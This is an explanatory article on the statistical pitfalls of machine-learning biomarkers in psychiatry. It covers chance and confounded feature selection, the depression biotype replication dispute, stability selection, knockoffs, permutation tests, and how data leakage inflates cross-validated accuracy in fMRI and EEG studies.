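*Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps* (Lane, Tripathy and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretrained models with logistic regression with a ridge penalty on plain functional connectivity, which gives 79,800 connections per person. The training sets had 578 people for autism and 301 for ADHD, and the results are averages over 100 random splits.

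| Diagnosis | Ridge-penalised connectivity | Ten pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 59.8% | 48.5% to 62.0% |
| ADHD | 57.0% | 56.8% to 61.1% |

These figures are balanced accuracies. The best pretrained model beat plain connectivity by 2.2 percentage points for autism and 4.1 for ADHD, but picking the best of ten models after seeing the results exaggerates such gains. The best model for autism was also the worst for ADHD. Lane and colleagues call this a null result, although several of the same models were clearly better than connectivity at recognising which task a person was doing in the scanner. They kept the pretrained networks fixed, and training them further on each diagnosis might have given different results.

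In healthy people, kernel ridge regression can far outperform a large pretrained network. Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026), in *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, predicted cognitive ability in 955 people. Kernel ridge regression on functional connectivity reached a correlation of 0.39 with actual scores, while the summaries from BrainLM, a pretrained network with 650 million parameters, reached 0.003. A smaller version of BrainLM reached 0.05. Marraffini and colleagues attribute the failure to pretraining the network to reconstruct scans. Heartbeat, breathing and head movement cause much of the variation in a scan, so the network mostly learns to reproduce that variation. When they retrained BrainLM to preserve the patterns of joint activity that they had found to predict cognition, it did about as well as kernel ridge regression on the original connections.

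## When the selected features are spurious

The features that a filter or a lasso selects may not reflect the biology of the disorder. The method can select a feature by chance, or because the feature tracks a confounder, something else associated with the outcome, such as how much patients moved in the scanner. A selected feature can also be one of many that carry the same information, so that a slightly different sample would have led the method to select another.

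### Features selected by chance

In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression* (2016), Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues looked for brain connections that tracked the symptoms of depression. They had just over 33,000 connections for each of 220 patients, along with ratings of 17 symptoms, and considered any connection that correlated with at least one symptom at p < 0.005. A connection unrelated to any symptom has 17 chances to pass this test, so if the symptoms are independent of one another, it passes about 8% of the time (1 − 0.995¹⁷). If all the connections were unrelated to the symptoms, some 2,700 would still pass, about 15 times as many as the roughly 176 the researchers eventually kept. Chance alone could therefore have produced all the connections they kept, although this does not show that it did.

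### Features that track a confounder

Features selected by chance fail on test subjects who were not used to select them. A confounded feature is harder to catch, because it does predict the outcome in the test set. Suppose 60% of the patients in a depression study smoke, compared with 20% of the controls. Smoking changes DNA methylation, and a model that could identify smokers perfectly from a methylation site would classify 60% of patients and 80% of controls correctly, a balanced accuracy of 70%. Cross-validation would confirm this figure, because every test portion comes from the same sample and has roughly the same smoking rates as the training portion. Recruiting more people in the same way would only make the estimate more precise. In a clinic where patients and controls smoked equally often, the model would do no better than chance.

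Body mass index can confound studies of inflammation in the same way. Suppose that it correlates at 0.5 with C-reactive protein and at 0.3 with the severity of depression, and that the protein has no other link with depression. The protein will then correlate with severity at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. It would help to predict severity, but body mass index would predict it better and cost less to measure.

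The best-known confounder in functional connectivity studies is head movement, which distorts the measured correlations between regions. Before fitting any model, Kassraian-Fard and colleagues chose autism and control groups that were similar on average in head movement, age and IQ, with equal numbers from each group at every site. They point out that a classifier could otherwise do well simply by recognising people with a low IQ. However, matching reduces the number of subjects. They also excluded women, people over 40 and people with an IQ below 80, so their results may not apply to those groups.

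Drysdale and colleagues instead discarded the parts of each scan in which the person moved, then checked the remaining data for effects of motion. Of the connections that differed between patients and controls, 0.7% also differed between people who moved a lot and people who moved little, compared with the 0.5% expected by chance at the threshold used. When they removed those connections and repeated the analysis, 99.1% of subjects stayed in the same group.

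Medication is harder to separate from illness, because doctors prescribe it for the symptoms that researchers want to predict. *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity* (Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues, 2024) found a pattern of connections that tracked insomnia in 328 patients with depression. Patients who took sleeping pills such as zolpidem, or one class of antidepressants, had scores on this pattern that indicated worse insomnia. The pattern might reflect poor sleep, the drugs or both.

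Adjusting for a confounder can also remove real effects. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, combined 151 people from a Dutch cohort with 36 from a treatment trial that used different head coils in its scanner. The trial patients averaged 15.8 points on a depression scale and took no antidepressants, while the cohort averaged 22.2 and a third of its members took them. A connection that reflected only the equipment would therefore have correlated with severity at about 0.21, positively or negatively. The researchers removed the average difference between sites from every connection. As they acknowledge, this also removes any real effect of depression that coincides with the differences between sites.

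### Interchangeable features

Many brain connections carry nearly the same information about a symptom. In *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression*, Grosenick, Shi and colleagues (2018) randomly resampled the 220 patients from Drysdale and colleagues' study 1,000 times. Across the resamples, the ten connections with the highest correlations all had similar ranges, from about 0.15 to 0.38, so their order was largely due to chance. When the researchers selected the 20 best connections from random subsets of 90% of the patients, only three connections appeared in more than 80% of the lists.

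Suppose 100 connections are equally good predictors, and two teams each publish the ten that correlate best in their own patients. If the chance errors are independent, the two lists will share one connection on average. Each team might conclude that the other's findings failed to replicate, even though every connection on both lists is a real predictor.

*Delineating disorder-general and disorder-specific dimensions of psychopathology from functional brain networks* related symptoms to connectivity in one sample of young patients and repeated the analysis in another. For the first three components, the symptom weights correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 between the samples, but the connection weights correlated at 0.18 at most. This could be because the connections were interchangeable or because their weights mostly fitted noise.

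Comparing all connections, rather than only selected ones, is a better way to tell whether two samples share a signal. In *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites*, the differences between patients and controls on 71,631 connections correlated at 0.49 between two data sets from different sites. *Common Brain Networks Between Major Depressive-Disorder Diagnosis and Symptoms of Depression* reports a figure of 0.37 for correlations between connections and symptom severity. The quirks of a single scanner cannot explain agreement between different sites, but medication might, because patients at every site may take it.

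### What a model's weights show

Even a perfect model can give a large weight to a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose that connection A measures severity s plus a distortion m from head movement, and that connection B measures only the distortion:

A = s + m

B = m

The best model is A − B, which recovers s exactly. B alone does not predict severity, but its weight is as large as A's because it cancels the noise in A. A weight can also have the wrong sign. If B were s/2 + m, it would rise with severity, but its weight in the best model, 2A − 2B, would be negative.

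A better guide is how strongly each feature varies together with the model's output. For a linear model with weights w, these covariances are

Σw

where Σ is the table of covariances between the features. If s and m are independent and each has a variance of 1, the covariance in the first example is 1 for A and 0 for B. In the second example it is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the sign is right as well. The covariances also reveal a good predictor that lasso dropped because it kept a near-copy instead. They are no help against overfitting, however, since they describe the output of a model that may itself have fitted noise, and a confounded feature will still look like a real one.

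### The depression biotypes

Drysdale and colleagues wanted to find out whether depression is really several illnesses with different patterns of brain connectivity, which they called biotypes. Their 220 patients came from two sites, and all were in a current episode that had not responded to at least two antidepressants. After selecting connections, the researchers used canonical correlation analysis. This method looks for weights a on the connections and b on the symptoms that give

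the highest correlation between Xa and Yb

where X is the table of selected connections and Y the table of symptoms. It then finds further pairs of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. One pair linked connectivity to anhedonia and slowed movement, and another linked it to anxiety and insomnia. The correlations were 0.95 and 0.97. The researchers then sorted patients by their two connectivity scores and settled on four clusters.

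Response to treatment seemed to differ by biotype. Of 124 patients who received transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends magnetic pulses through the skull to the brain, 83% of those in biotype 1 and 61% in biotype 3 improved by more than a quarter. Only 25% in biotype 2 and 30% in biotype 4 improved that much, though biotype 2 had just 16 patients. A classifier that used connectivity and biotype predicted who would improve with 90% accuracy in cross-validation, and did about as well in 30 further patients. Using symptoms alone gave 63% accuracy in cross-validation.

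Dinga and colleagues repeated the clustering procedure in their 187 people, of whom 63 had depression, 47 had an anxiety disorder and 77 had both. From 37,675 connections, they kept the 150 that correlated most strongly with any of 17 symptoms, which gave the same ratio of connections to patients as in the original study. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, and a standard significance test gave p < 0.0001. But that test doesn't account for how they had chosen the 150 connections. When they shuffled the symptom ratings among patients and redid both the selection and the canonical correlation analysis, the shuffled data gave correlations just as high (p = 0.64 and 0.99). In ten-fold cross-validation, the correlations in held-out patients averaged 0.07 and −0.07.

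Correlations close to 1 are in fact what this method should give with pure noise. For normally distributed data with p connections, q symptoms and n patients, the highest squared correlation in large samples is about

(√(u(1 − v)) + √(v(1 − u)))², with u = p/n and v = q/n

provided that p + q is smaller than n. For the Dutch data this gives a correlation of 0.99, even without any selection. For 176 connections, 17 symptoms and 220 patients it gives 0.98, about the same as the higher correlation in the original study. The size of the original correlations is therefore no evidence of a real relationship.

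The clusters had a similar problem, because the clustering method returns groups whether or not any exist. Three clusters fitted the Dutch data best. Dinga and colleagues simulated patients from a single normal distribution with no groups in it, and the simulated clusters often scored as well as those in the Dutch data (p = 0.45). Leaving out one patient noticeably changed the results. They also argue that dividing a continuous scale into biotypes would make treatment forecasts worse, because two nearly identical patients on either side of a boundary might get forecasts of 80% and 20%.

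Dinga and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the biotypes. Their patients were less ill than those in the original study, with 18% in remission when scanned, and rated their own symptoms instead of being rated by clinicians. They also credit the original study with some indirect evidence. Drysdale and colleagues had assigned a separate group of patients to biotypes by connectivity alone, and each biotype's symptom profile was similar to the one in the first group, which would be hard to explain if connectivity and symptoms were unrelated. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a database of replications, lists one replication of the original study and records it as failed, but Dinga and colleagues say theirs was not a direct replication.

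In their reply, Grosenick and colleagues, who included several members of the original team, reanalyzed the data from the 220 patients. They tested the first correlation on held-out patients, which the original study had not done, and also tried adding a ridge penalty. The table compares their results with those of Dinga and colleagues and of a later study by Dunlop and colleagues.

| Analysis | Patients | Connections kept | Penalty | Held-out correlation |
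|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinga and colleagues | 187 | 150 | None | 0.07 |
| Grosenick and colleagues | 220 | 190 | None | About 0.1 |
| Grosenick and colleagues | 220 | 20 | None | 0.56 |
| Grosenick and colleagues | 220 | 160 | Ridge | 0.74 |
| Dunlop and colleagues | 328 | Chosen within training sets | Ridge | 0.49 |

Even in the original data, the method failed on held-out patients when it used nearly as many connections as there were patients, but it did much better with 20 connections. The failure in the Dutch data therefore shows that the original procedure overfits badly, but not that connectivity and symptoms are unrelated. The figure of 0.74 is probably too high, because Grosenick and colleagues used the same held-out results both to pick the best of more than a thousand combinations of penalties and numbers of connections and to measure its performance. They acknowledge that an unbiased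 estimate would need a further test set.

Grosenick and colleagues also argued that mixing depression with anxiety disorders could hide real relationships, since anxiety might have different causes in each. In a similarly mixed sample of 184 patients, they found more correlations than expected by chance for 10 of 16 symptoms, compared with 14 of 16 in the original sample, and the effects were smaller. They did not correct this sample for differences between its four scanners because they wanted to imitate the Dutch analysis, although the published paper by Dinga and colleagues describes such a correction. Without it, some of the correlations may reflect the scanners.

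Dunlop and colleagues, again including members of the original team, used patients from a single scanner and tuned the penalty by nested cross-validation. The correlation between connectivity and symptoms was 0.91 in the training patients and 0.49 in held-out ones, so the shared variance fell from 83% to 24%. Three patterns persisted in the held-out patients, one each for mood and anxiety, anhedonia, and insomnia, which had gone together with anxiety in the original study. The best solution again had four clusters, which scored better than clusters from shuffled data (p = 0.004), but the researchers say that patients did not fall into markedly separate groups. Patients in the two clusters with less anhedonia responded better to magnetic stimulation (p = 0.031). Some of the patients had also been in the original study, and Dunlop and colleagues do not call their work a replication.

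Other groups have found different subtypes. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, describes a study of 1,148 patients and 1,079 controls that found two. Verma et al. (2026) also used canonical correlation analysis followed by clustering, and found one cluster with high childhood trauma scores and another with scores comparable to those of healthy people. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* used theory to choose a small number of features instead of searching through thousands of connections, though it too urges caution. These studies used different features and patients, so they do not directly contradict one another, but they do not confirm the original four biotypes either. The evidence for some continuous relationship between connectivity and symptoms is considerably better than the evidence for distinct types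 of depression.

### Overlap and stability selection

A simple check on a list of features is to repeat the selection on random subsets of the subjects and count how many features two lists share. Two random lists of k features out of p share k²/p on average, so researchers can correct for chance with

(number shared − k²/p) / (k − k²/p)

This measure is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for random ones. If two lists of 50 features, each chosen from the same 10,000, share 20, it is 0.40.

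The overlap in selected features can be misleadingly high if the subsets share many subjects. Two random subsets of 90% of a sample share about 90% of their members, so a feature that correlates with the outcome by chance in one will usually do so in the other. Comparing two halves that share no subjects avoids this, but each half is a much smaller sample.

Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed in 2010, turns this idea into a limit on false selections. The researcher draws many random halves of the sample, selects features in each, and keeps only those that appear in at least a proportion π of the halves. If each half yields q features on average, the expected number of false selections, E[V], satisfies

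E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With q = 50, π = 0.9 and p = 10,000, the limit is 2,500/8,000, or about 0.31 false selections.

The limit comes from pairing each half with the subjects left over. A useless feature appears in one half's list with a probability of at most q/p. The two halves of a pair have no subjects in common, so it appears in both lists with a probability of at most (q/p)². A feature that appears in a proportion π of all the halves must appear in both lists for a proportion of at least 2π − 1 of the pairs. The probability that a useless feature does this is at most (q/p)² / (2π − 1), and multiplying by the number of features, p, gives the limit.

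This reasoning assumes that every useless feature is equally likely to be selected, and that the selection method does at least as well as random guessing. The first assumption probably fails for brain connections, because useless connections that correlate with useful ones are selected more often than other useless ones.

Stability selection also misses many real features. Suppose that a study measures 10,000 features, nearly all of them useless, and a filter keeps the 50 strongest. If one feature has a true correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and the study has 100 patients, that feature would appear in only about a quarter of the halves on average. It would take about 350 patients for it to appear in 90% of them. Interchangeable features are even more likely to be missed. If lasso keeps one of ten near-copies at random in each half, each copy appears in about 10% of the halves, and the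 researcher discards all ten. Grouping correlated features beforehand reduces this problem.

### Knockoffs

Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced another method, knockoffs, in 2015. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but is made without looking at the outcome. The researcher then fits a model to the originals and copies together and calculates, for each feature,

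W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its copy|

For a useless feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values indicates how many of the large positive ones are false. To keep the expected share of false selections to 10%, the researcher finds the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10

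and selects the features with W ≥ t. If 40 features have W ≥ t and three have W ≤ −t, the ratio is 4/40, which is just low enough. Because of the 1 in the formula, the method selects either at least ten features or none at this level. It will usually find nothing if only five features are useful.

The original version needs more subjects than features. A later version works with more features than subjects, but the researcher has to know how all the features vary together. This is realistic for genetic variants, whose correlations geneticists can estimate from large reference samples, but much less so for 30,000 connections in 80 patients. Correlated features also reduce the method's power. If two connections are nearly identical, the copy of each must be nearly identical to the original too, and W will be close to zero even if both are useful.

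### Permuting the whole analysis

Dinga and colleagues shuffled the outcomes and repeated their entire analysis 1,999 times. This procedure tests whether the features are related to the outcomes at all, but it doesn't identify which features are responsible. Each repetition has to include feature selection. If researchers shuffle the outcomes only after selecting features, those features have been chosen to fit the real outcomes but not the shuffled ones, so the p-value is too small.

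The test has little power if the measure of success is near its maximum in shuffled data. The first correlation in the Dutch study was typically about 0.99 after shuffling, so even a strong real relationship could hardly have exceeded it. Dunlop and colleagues avoided this problem by using the correlation in held-out patients, which averages about zero when the data are shuffled. Their three patterns, with held-out correlations of 0.23 to 0.47, passed the test.

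Permutation also assumes that, without a real relationship, any patient's symptoms could equally well have belonged to any other patient. This is untrue if study sites differ in both their scanners and the severity of their patients. Researchers can then shuffle only within each site, but this ignores any real differences between sites. They cannot do the same for a confounder that nobody recorded. If researchers did not record smoking, a methylation site that reflects smoking really is related to the diagnosis in that sample, so it can pass stability selection, knockoffs and permutation.

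## Leakage from selecting features on the whole data set

Leakage means that information about the test subjects reaches a model before researchers test it. It often happens when researchers select the features that best predict the outcome in the whole sample and only then split the subjects for cross-validation.

The standard demonstration is a simulation in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. Each simulated data set has 50 subjects in two equal groups and 5,000 features that are pure noise, so any classifier has a true error rate of 50% on new subjects. The researcher uses all 50 subjects to select the 100 features most correlated with group membership. Cross-validation then tests a classifier that uses only those features and gives each person the label of the most similar training subject. Over 50 simulated data sets, the average cross-validation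 error was 3%.

In every round of cross-validation, the classifier correctly trains on some subjects and predicts the others without access to their labels, but the researcher has already used those labels to choose the features. Each of the 100 selected features differs between the groups by about 0.75 standard deviations in the sample, purely by chance, and the held-out subjects contribute their share of that difference. If the researcher had selected features using only the training subjects, the average difference among the held-out subjects would have been zero.

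More folds, or repeated cross-validation with new random splits, would not reveal the problem, because every round uses the same 100 features. More subjects help only slowly. Take the simple classifier from earlier sections, which weights each feature by the estimated difference between the groups. If a researcher keeps the best 100 of 5,000 noise features using everyone's labels, its accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation should be roughly

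Φ(23/√n)

| Subjects | Accuracy in cross-validation | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Over 99% | 50% |
| 200 | 95% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 50% |

A permutation test that repeats the whole analysis on shuffled outcomes, like the one Dinga and colleagues used, can detect this leakage, because a leaky analysis will still show high accuracy.

### Nested cross-validation step by step

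Nested cross-validation avoids the error by treating every step that depends on the data as part of the model. In the version below, the steps marked "learned" use only the training subjects.

1. Divide the subjects into ten outer parts, keeping all recordings from one person in the same part.
2. Set one part aside as the test subjects. The other nine parts are the training subjects.
3. Learned: estimate how to fill in missing values.
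4. Learned: calculate each feature's average and standard deviation, for scaling.
5. Learned: estimate the corrections for site and for covariates such as age or head movement.
6. Learned: select the features.
7. Learned: tune the settings, such as the size of the penalty. Split the training subjects into ten inner parts, repeat steps 3 to 6 inside each inner training portion, and keep the setting that predicts the inner held-out subjects best.
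8. Learned: fit the model to all the training subjects with that setting.
9. Apply the results of steps 3 to 8, unchanged, to the test subjects and record the predictions.
10. Return to step 2 with the next outer part and learn everything again, until every subject has one prediction.

This takes a lot of computing. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the number of model fits as

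K₀ × (K₁ × L + 1)

where K₀ is the number of outer parts, K₁ the number of inner parts and L the number of settings to compare. With ten outer parts, ten inner parts and 20 settings, that is 2,010 fits.

The result estimates how well the whole procedure works on a sample of about this size, not the accuracy of any single model, because the ten rounds may produce different lists of features. To get a model for future patients, the researcher runs steps 3 to 8 once more on all the subjects.

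Lewis, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *nestedcv*, tested the method on a larger version of the textbook example, with 50,000 noise features, and kept the best 100. When they selected features using all the subjects and then split the subjects into a training set and a test set, the AUC was far above chance. Nested cross-validation gave an AUC close to 0.5. Splitting the subjects once and selecting features in the training set also gave an AUC close to 0.5, but its results varied more between repetitions because each test set was small.

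Their software selects features once in each outer training portion, before the inner split, instead of repeating the selection as in step 7. This makes the inner scores too high. In 68 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, the inner scores gave an AUC of 0.863 for predicting response to a drug, compared with 0.783 for the outer test subjects. The shortcut may lead to a poorer choice of penalty, but the outer AUC is still a fair estimate because the outer test subjects played no part in the selection.

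### Selection and tuning on pure noise

Feature selection and tuning can both cause leakage, and Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, measured how much each contributes. They had surveyed 55 autism studies and found that smaller studies reported higher accuracy. To test whether faulty validation could explain this, they simulated 50 noise features for 20 to 1,000 subjects, half in each group, and repeated this 50 times at each sample size.

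They tested two kinds of model with five validation schemes. One combined recursive feature elimination with a support vector machine whose boundary can be curved. The other was a logistic regression fitted to the ten features with the largest t statistics.

| Scheme | Selection uses | Tuning uses | Accuracy on pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | Training subjects | Training subjects | About 50% |
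| Nested cross-validation | Training subjects | Training subjects | About 50% |
| Ordinary cross-validation | Everyone | Everyone | Above 50%, even with 1,000 subjects |
| Partly nested | Everyone | Training subjects | Above 50% at every sample size |
| Partly nested | Training subjects | Everyone | Close to 50% |

In the last scheme, where only tuning leaked, the support vector machine performed significantly above chance at 56% of the sample sizes and the logistic regression at only one. Leakage from selection therefore did much more harm than leakage from tuning. Vabalas and colleagues caution that their models relied heavily on selection, and that tuning could matter more in a study that selects few features or none. With 100 subjects, a finer grid of settings increased the bias of the support vector machine but not that of the logistic regression.

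The bias also grew with the number of candidate features, and faster for recursive feature elimination than for the t-test. Fifty features is very few for psychiatric imaging. The calculation behind the first table gives a cross-validated accuracy of about 65% for the best ten of 50 noise features in 100 subjects, and 55% in 1,000 subjects. For the best 100 of 5,000 noise features, the accuracies are 99% and 77%.

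Leakage can also hide the benefit of a larger sample. In another simulation, ten of the 50 features truly differed between the groups, by half a standard deviation each. Under nested cross-validation, accuracy rose with the number of subjects and levelled off at about 77% with around 700 subjects, close to the best possible 79%. Ordinary cross-validation often gave 100% with fewer than 60 subjects, so a researcher who relied on it could conclude that a small study had produced a better model than a large one.

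### Five kinds of leakage in brain scans

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured the effects of leakage in real data. They used functional connectivity from four data sets of children and young people:

- the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, with up to 7,969 participants
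- the Healthy Brain Network, with up to 1,201
- the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort, with up to 1,126
- the Human Connectome Project Development data set, with up to 605

In each data set, the researchers predicted age, score on a reasoning test (matrix reasoning) and attention problems. Age is easy to predict from these scans, reasoning is harder, and attention problems are close to impossible. For the main model, they selected 5% of the 35,778 connections and fitted a ridge regression, using five-fold cross-validation repeated 100 times. They then introduced one kind of leakage at a time. The table gives the results for the Human Connectome Project data. The first row shows the correlation between predicted and actual values without leakage, and the other rows show how much each kind of leakage changed it.

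| Analysis | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Features selected on everyone | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| 20% of subjects duplicated | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Relatives in both training and test sets | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Covariates removed using everyone | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

The fifth kind of leakage, correcting for site using everyone, changed the correlations by 0.01 at most.

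Selecting features on the whole data set made a model of attention problems appear to explain 22% of the variance, with a correlation of 0.48 between predicted and actual scores. Without this leakage, the model's squared errors were larger than those from predicting the average for every child. Across all four data sets, leaky selection raised the correlation by between 0.03 and 0.52. Results were similar for structural connections, which trace the brain's wiring.

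Leaky selection also changed which connections the model relied on. The leaky model's weights correlated at only 0.39 to 0.72 with those of the model without leakage. A researcher who interpreted the leaky model's weights would therefore partly be describing different connections.

Duplicates can enter a data set by accident, but more likely they arise because researchers treat several scans of one person as scans of different people. A model can then predict a test subject's outcome by matching their scan to one from the same person in the training set.

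Leakage through relatives had little effect partly because most participants had no relatives in the study. When Rosenblatt and colleagues restricted the ABCD data to 563 pairs of twins, putting one twin in the training set and the other in the test set raised the correlation by 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two outcomes.

Leakage from covariate correction was the only kind that consistently made models look worse. The correction removes the part of each connection that a covariate such as head movement can predict. If researchers fit it on the training and test subjects together, each connection's correlation with head movement is exactly zero across the whole sample. A connection that still correlates slightly positively with head movement in the training subjects must then correlate negatively in the test subjects. A model that learns the positive correlation will predict in the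 wrong direction when it is tested, which probably explains the lower scores.

### Why weak signals and small samples suffer most

Leaky selection does the most harm when the signal is weak and the sample is small, and psychiatric studies combine both conditions. A connection strongly related to age will be in the top 5% whether it is ranked in the training subjects or in the whole sample, so including the test subjects hardly changes the list of selected connections. If no connection is related to attention problems, every connection on the list is there by chance, partly because of chance correlations in the test subjects.

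The 5% of useless connections that correlate most strongly with the outcome have correlations of at least about 1.96/√n, positive or negative, where n is the number of subjects. That threshold is 0.20 with 100 subjects, 0.09 with 500 and 0.02 with 7,900. Each useless connection selected in a small sample therefore brings a larger false correlation into the test than one selected in a large sample.

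Rosenblatt and colleagues' results fit this account. The full ABCD data set, by far the largest, was the least affected by leaky selection. But when they drew random samples of 400 children from it, leaky selection raised the correlation for reasoning by between 0.17 and 0.67, even after they took the median of ten repetitions.

The milder kinds of leakage also had unpredictable effects in small samples. With 100 children from ABCD, putting relatives in both the training and test sets changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25 in a single run of cross-validation. With 400 children, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. Repeating the cross-validation and taking the median narrowed these ranges but did not remove the inflation from leaky feature selection or duplicated subjects.

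### Studies of psychiatric patients

In 2020, Zhdanov and colleagues predicted response to the antidepressant escitalopram from 6,424 EEG features. To choose the features, they drew 100 random samples of 80% of the patients, ran a t-test on every feature in each sample, and kept the features that passed in enough of the samples. They ran cross-validation after choosing the features.

Every patient takes part in most of the repeated draws, so every patient's outcome influences the final list, even though the draws resemble stability selection and look like a safeguard against chance findings. Shim, Lee and Hwang (2021), in *Inflated prediction accuracy of neuropsychiatric biomarkers caused by data leakage*, tested the same procedure on EEG recordings from 58 people with post-traumatic stress disorder and 58 healthy controls, with 5,940 features per person. They ran it on all participants,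 as in the earlier study, and separately within each training portion. They also tried it on simulated data in which some features carried real signal. The table shows accuracy averaged over five cut-offs for keeping a feature.

| Data | Classifier | Selected on everyone | Selected in training portions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | Support vector machine | 77% | 68% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | Linear discriminant analysis | 80% | 68% |
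| Simulated | Support vector machine | 80% | 59% |
| Simulated | Linear discriminant analysis | 82% | 62% |

An accuracy of 68% suggests a real difference between the patients and the controls, but leakage made the difference look considerably larger. Shim and colleagues claim only that the design of the escitalopram study could not rule out this bias, not that its result was necessarily wrong.

Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, found a similar effect in three public data sets with 84, 28 and 77 people. They reduced roughly 400 EEG features to ten, and including the test subjects in the selection raised measured accuracy by 10, 7 and 9 percentage points. In another analysis they kept half of the features, and the leakage made almost no difference. A milder selection is less likely to favour features that fit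 the test subjects only by chance.

Splitting each person's recording between the training and test sets inflated accuracy much more. EEG researchers often cut a recording into pieces a few seconds long to get more training examples. If they divide the pieces at random, the same people appear in both sets, much as in Rosenblatt and colleagues' experiment with duplicates. With ten-second pieces and a model built from decision trees, accuracy was 94% to 97% when one person's pieces could appear in both sets, and 65% to 82% when they were kept in one set. Using a large pretrained network doesn't prevent the problem. The accuracy of one such network fell from 89% to 59% in the data set with 77 people when each person's pieces were kept together.

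### Which steps need the most care

*Recommendations and future directions for supervised machine learning in psychiatry* treats selecting features and filling in missing values on the whole data set as equally clear examples of leakage. Both break the rule that test subjects should not influence the model. However, later measurements suggest that steps that use the outcome are far more dangerous than steps that ignore it.

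The clearest comparison comes from *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, in which Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) changed only how they selected the features. They used 22,277 measures of gene expression in blood from 19 controls and 40 patients with Parkinson's disease, a neurological disorder. They kept 50 measures and fitted an elastic net.

| How they ranked the measures | AUC, ranked on everyone | AUC, ranked in training portions |
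|---|---|---|
| By difference between patients and controls | 0.998 | 0.711 |
| By variance, ignoring the diagnosis | 0.502 | 0.518 |

When the researchers ranked features by variance on the whole data set, the result was not inflated, but the model was useless. When they ranked features by the difference between the groups, the model was useful if they did the ranking inside the training portions, and looked almost perfect if they did it on the whole data set. The inflation can be smaller. *A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers*, a study of people with mild cognitive impairment, reports that selecting proteins on the whole data set raised one result from 0.737 to 0.773.

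Roth (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, using 2,047 public data sets from many fields. Scaling the features with averages from the whole data set had almost no effect on the AUC. Picking the best of ten models by their results on the test set raised it by 0.040 on average. Duplicates did more harm in models that can memorise individual cases, such as unrestricted decision trees, than in simple ones such as logistic regression.

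Selecting features on all subjects had little effect on average in that comparison. It raised the AUC by an average of 0.001 in 72 data sets with fewer features than subjects, and by 0.018 in 49 data sets with more than one feature for every ten subjects. But the typical data set had about 1,900 subjects and 18 features, far fewer features per subject than a psychiatric imaging or genetic study. The largest increases, of up to 0.10, occurred in data sets with about as many features as subjects. In the Parkinson's study, which had 378 features per subject, the increase was 0.287.

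Even with careful feature selection, a result can be unsound because information about the test subjects can reach the model in many other ways. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) audited an autism classifier with a reported balanced accuracy of 99.9% in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*. They found five leaks, none of them in feature selection, and closed them in stages. The brain scans came from 871 people at 17 sites, and the corrected analysis tested each site with models trained on the other 16.

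| Stage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| As first reported | 99.9% |
| Two questionnaire data sets removed | 63.7% |
| Real model outputs used, and no model chosen by its test results | 55.7% |
| Predictions combined without using the test site, and a better model reported | 64.6% |
| Site correction estimated from the training sites only | 63.2% |

The questionnaires caused most of the inflation. Each had ten items, and the "diagnosis" in those data sets was whether the total score passed a cut-off, so a model only had to learn to add up the items. The second stage removed two leaks. One set of predictions had been random numbers generated from the diagnosis, and the researchers had kept the version of the network that did best on the test site. The increase at the next stage came from switching to a better model, since closing a leak does not improve predictions.

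The site correction is less clear-cut. Ubaida and colleagues used the test site's own scans, without diagnoses, to correct for its scanner, and compared the results with those from leaving the site uncorrected. The correction raised a random forest's AUC from 0.628 to 0.658 but did not improve a neural network's. Rosenblatt and colleagues had found almost no effect, but their training and test subjects came from the same sites. Whether this counts as leakage depends on how clinicians would use the model. A hospital could apply the same correction only if it could collect a batch of scans before making its first prediction.

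### How common the error is

Estimates of how many papers contain leakage vary widely between fields. Rosenblatt and colleagues think that selecting features on the whole data set is probably rare in studies of brain connectivity. They cite a review in which 10 of 57 brain imaging studies may have reduced the number of features before splitting the data. That figure may overstate the problem, because some reduction methods, such as principal component analysis, ignore the outcome.

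The error is much more common in EEG research. Racz and Csukly checked 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia and found leaky feature selection in 34. In 41 papers, pieces of one person's recording could appear in both the training set and the test set. Fourteen papers had both problems, so 61 (64%) had at least one. Some of the other papers described their methods too vaguely to judge.

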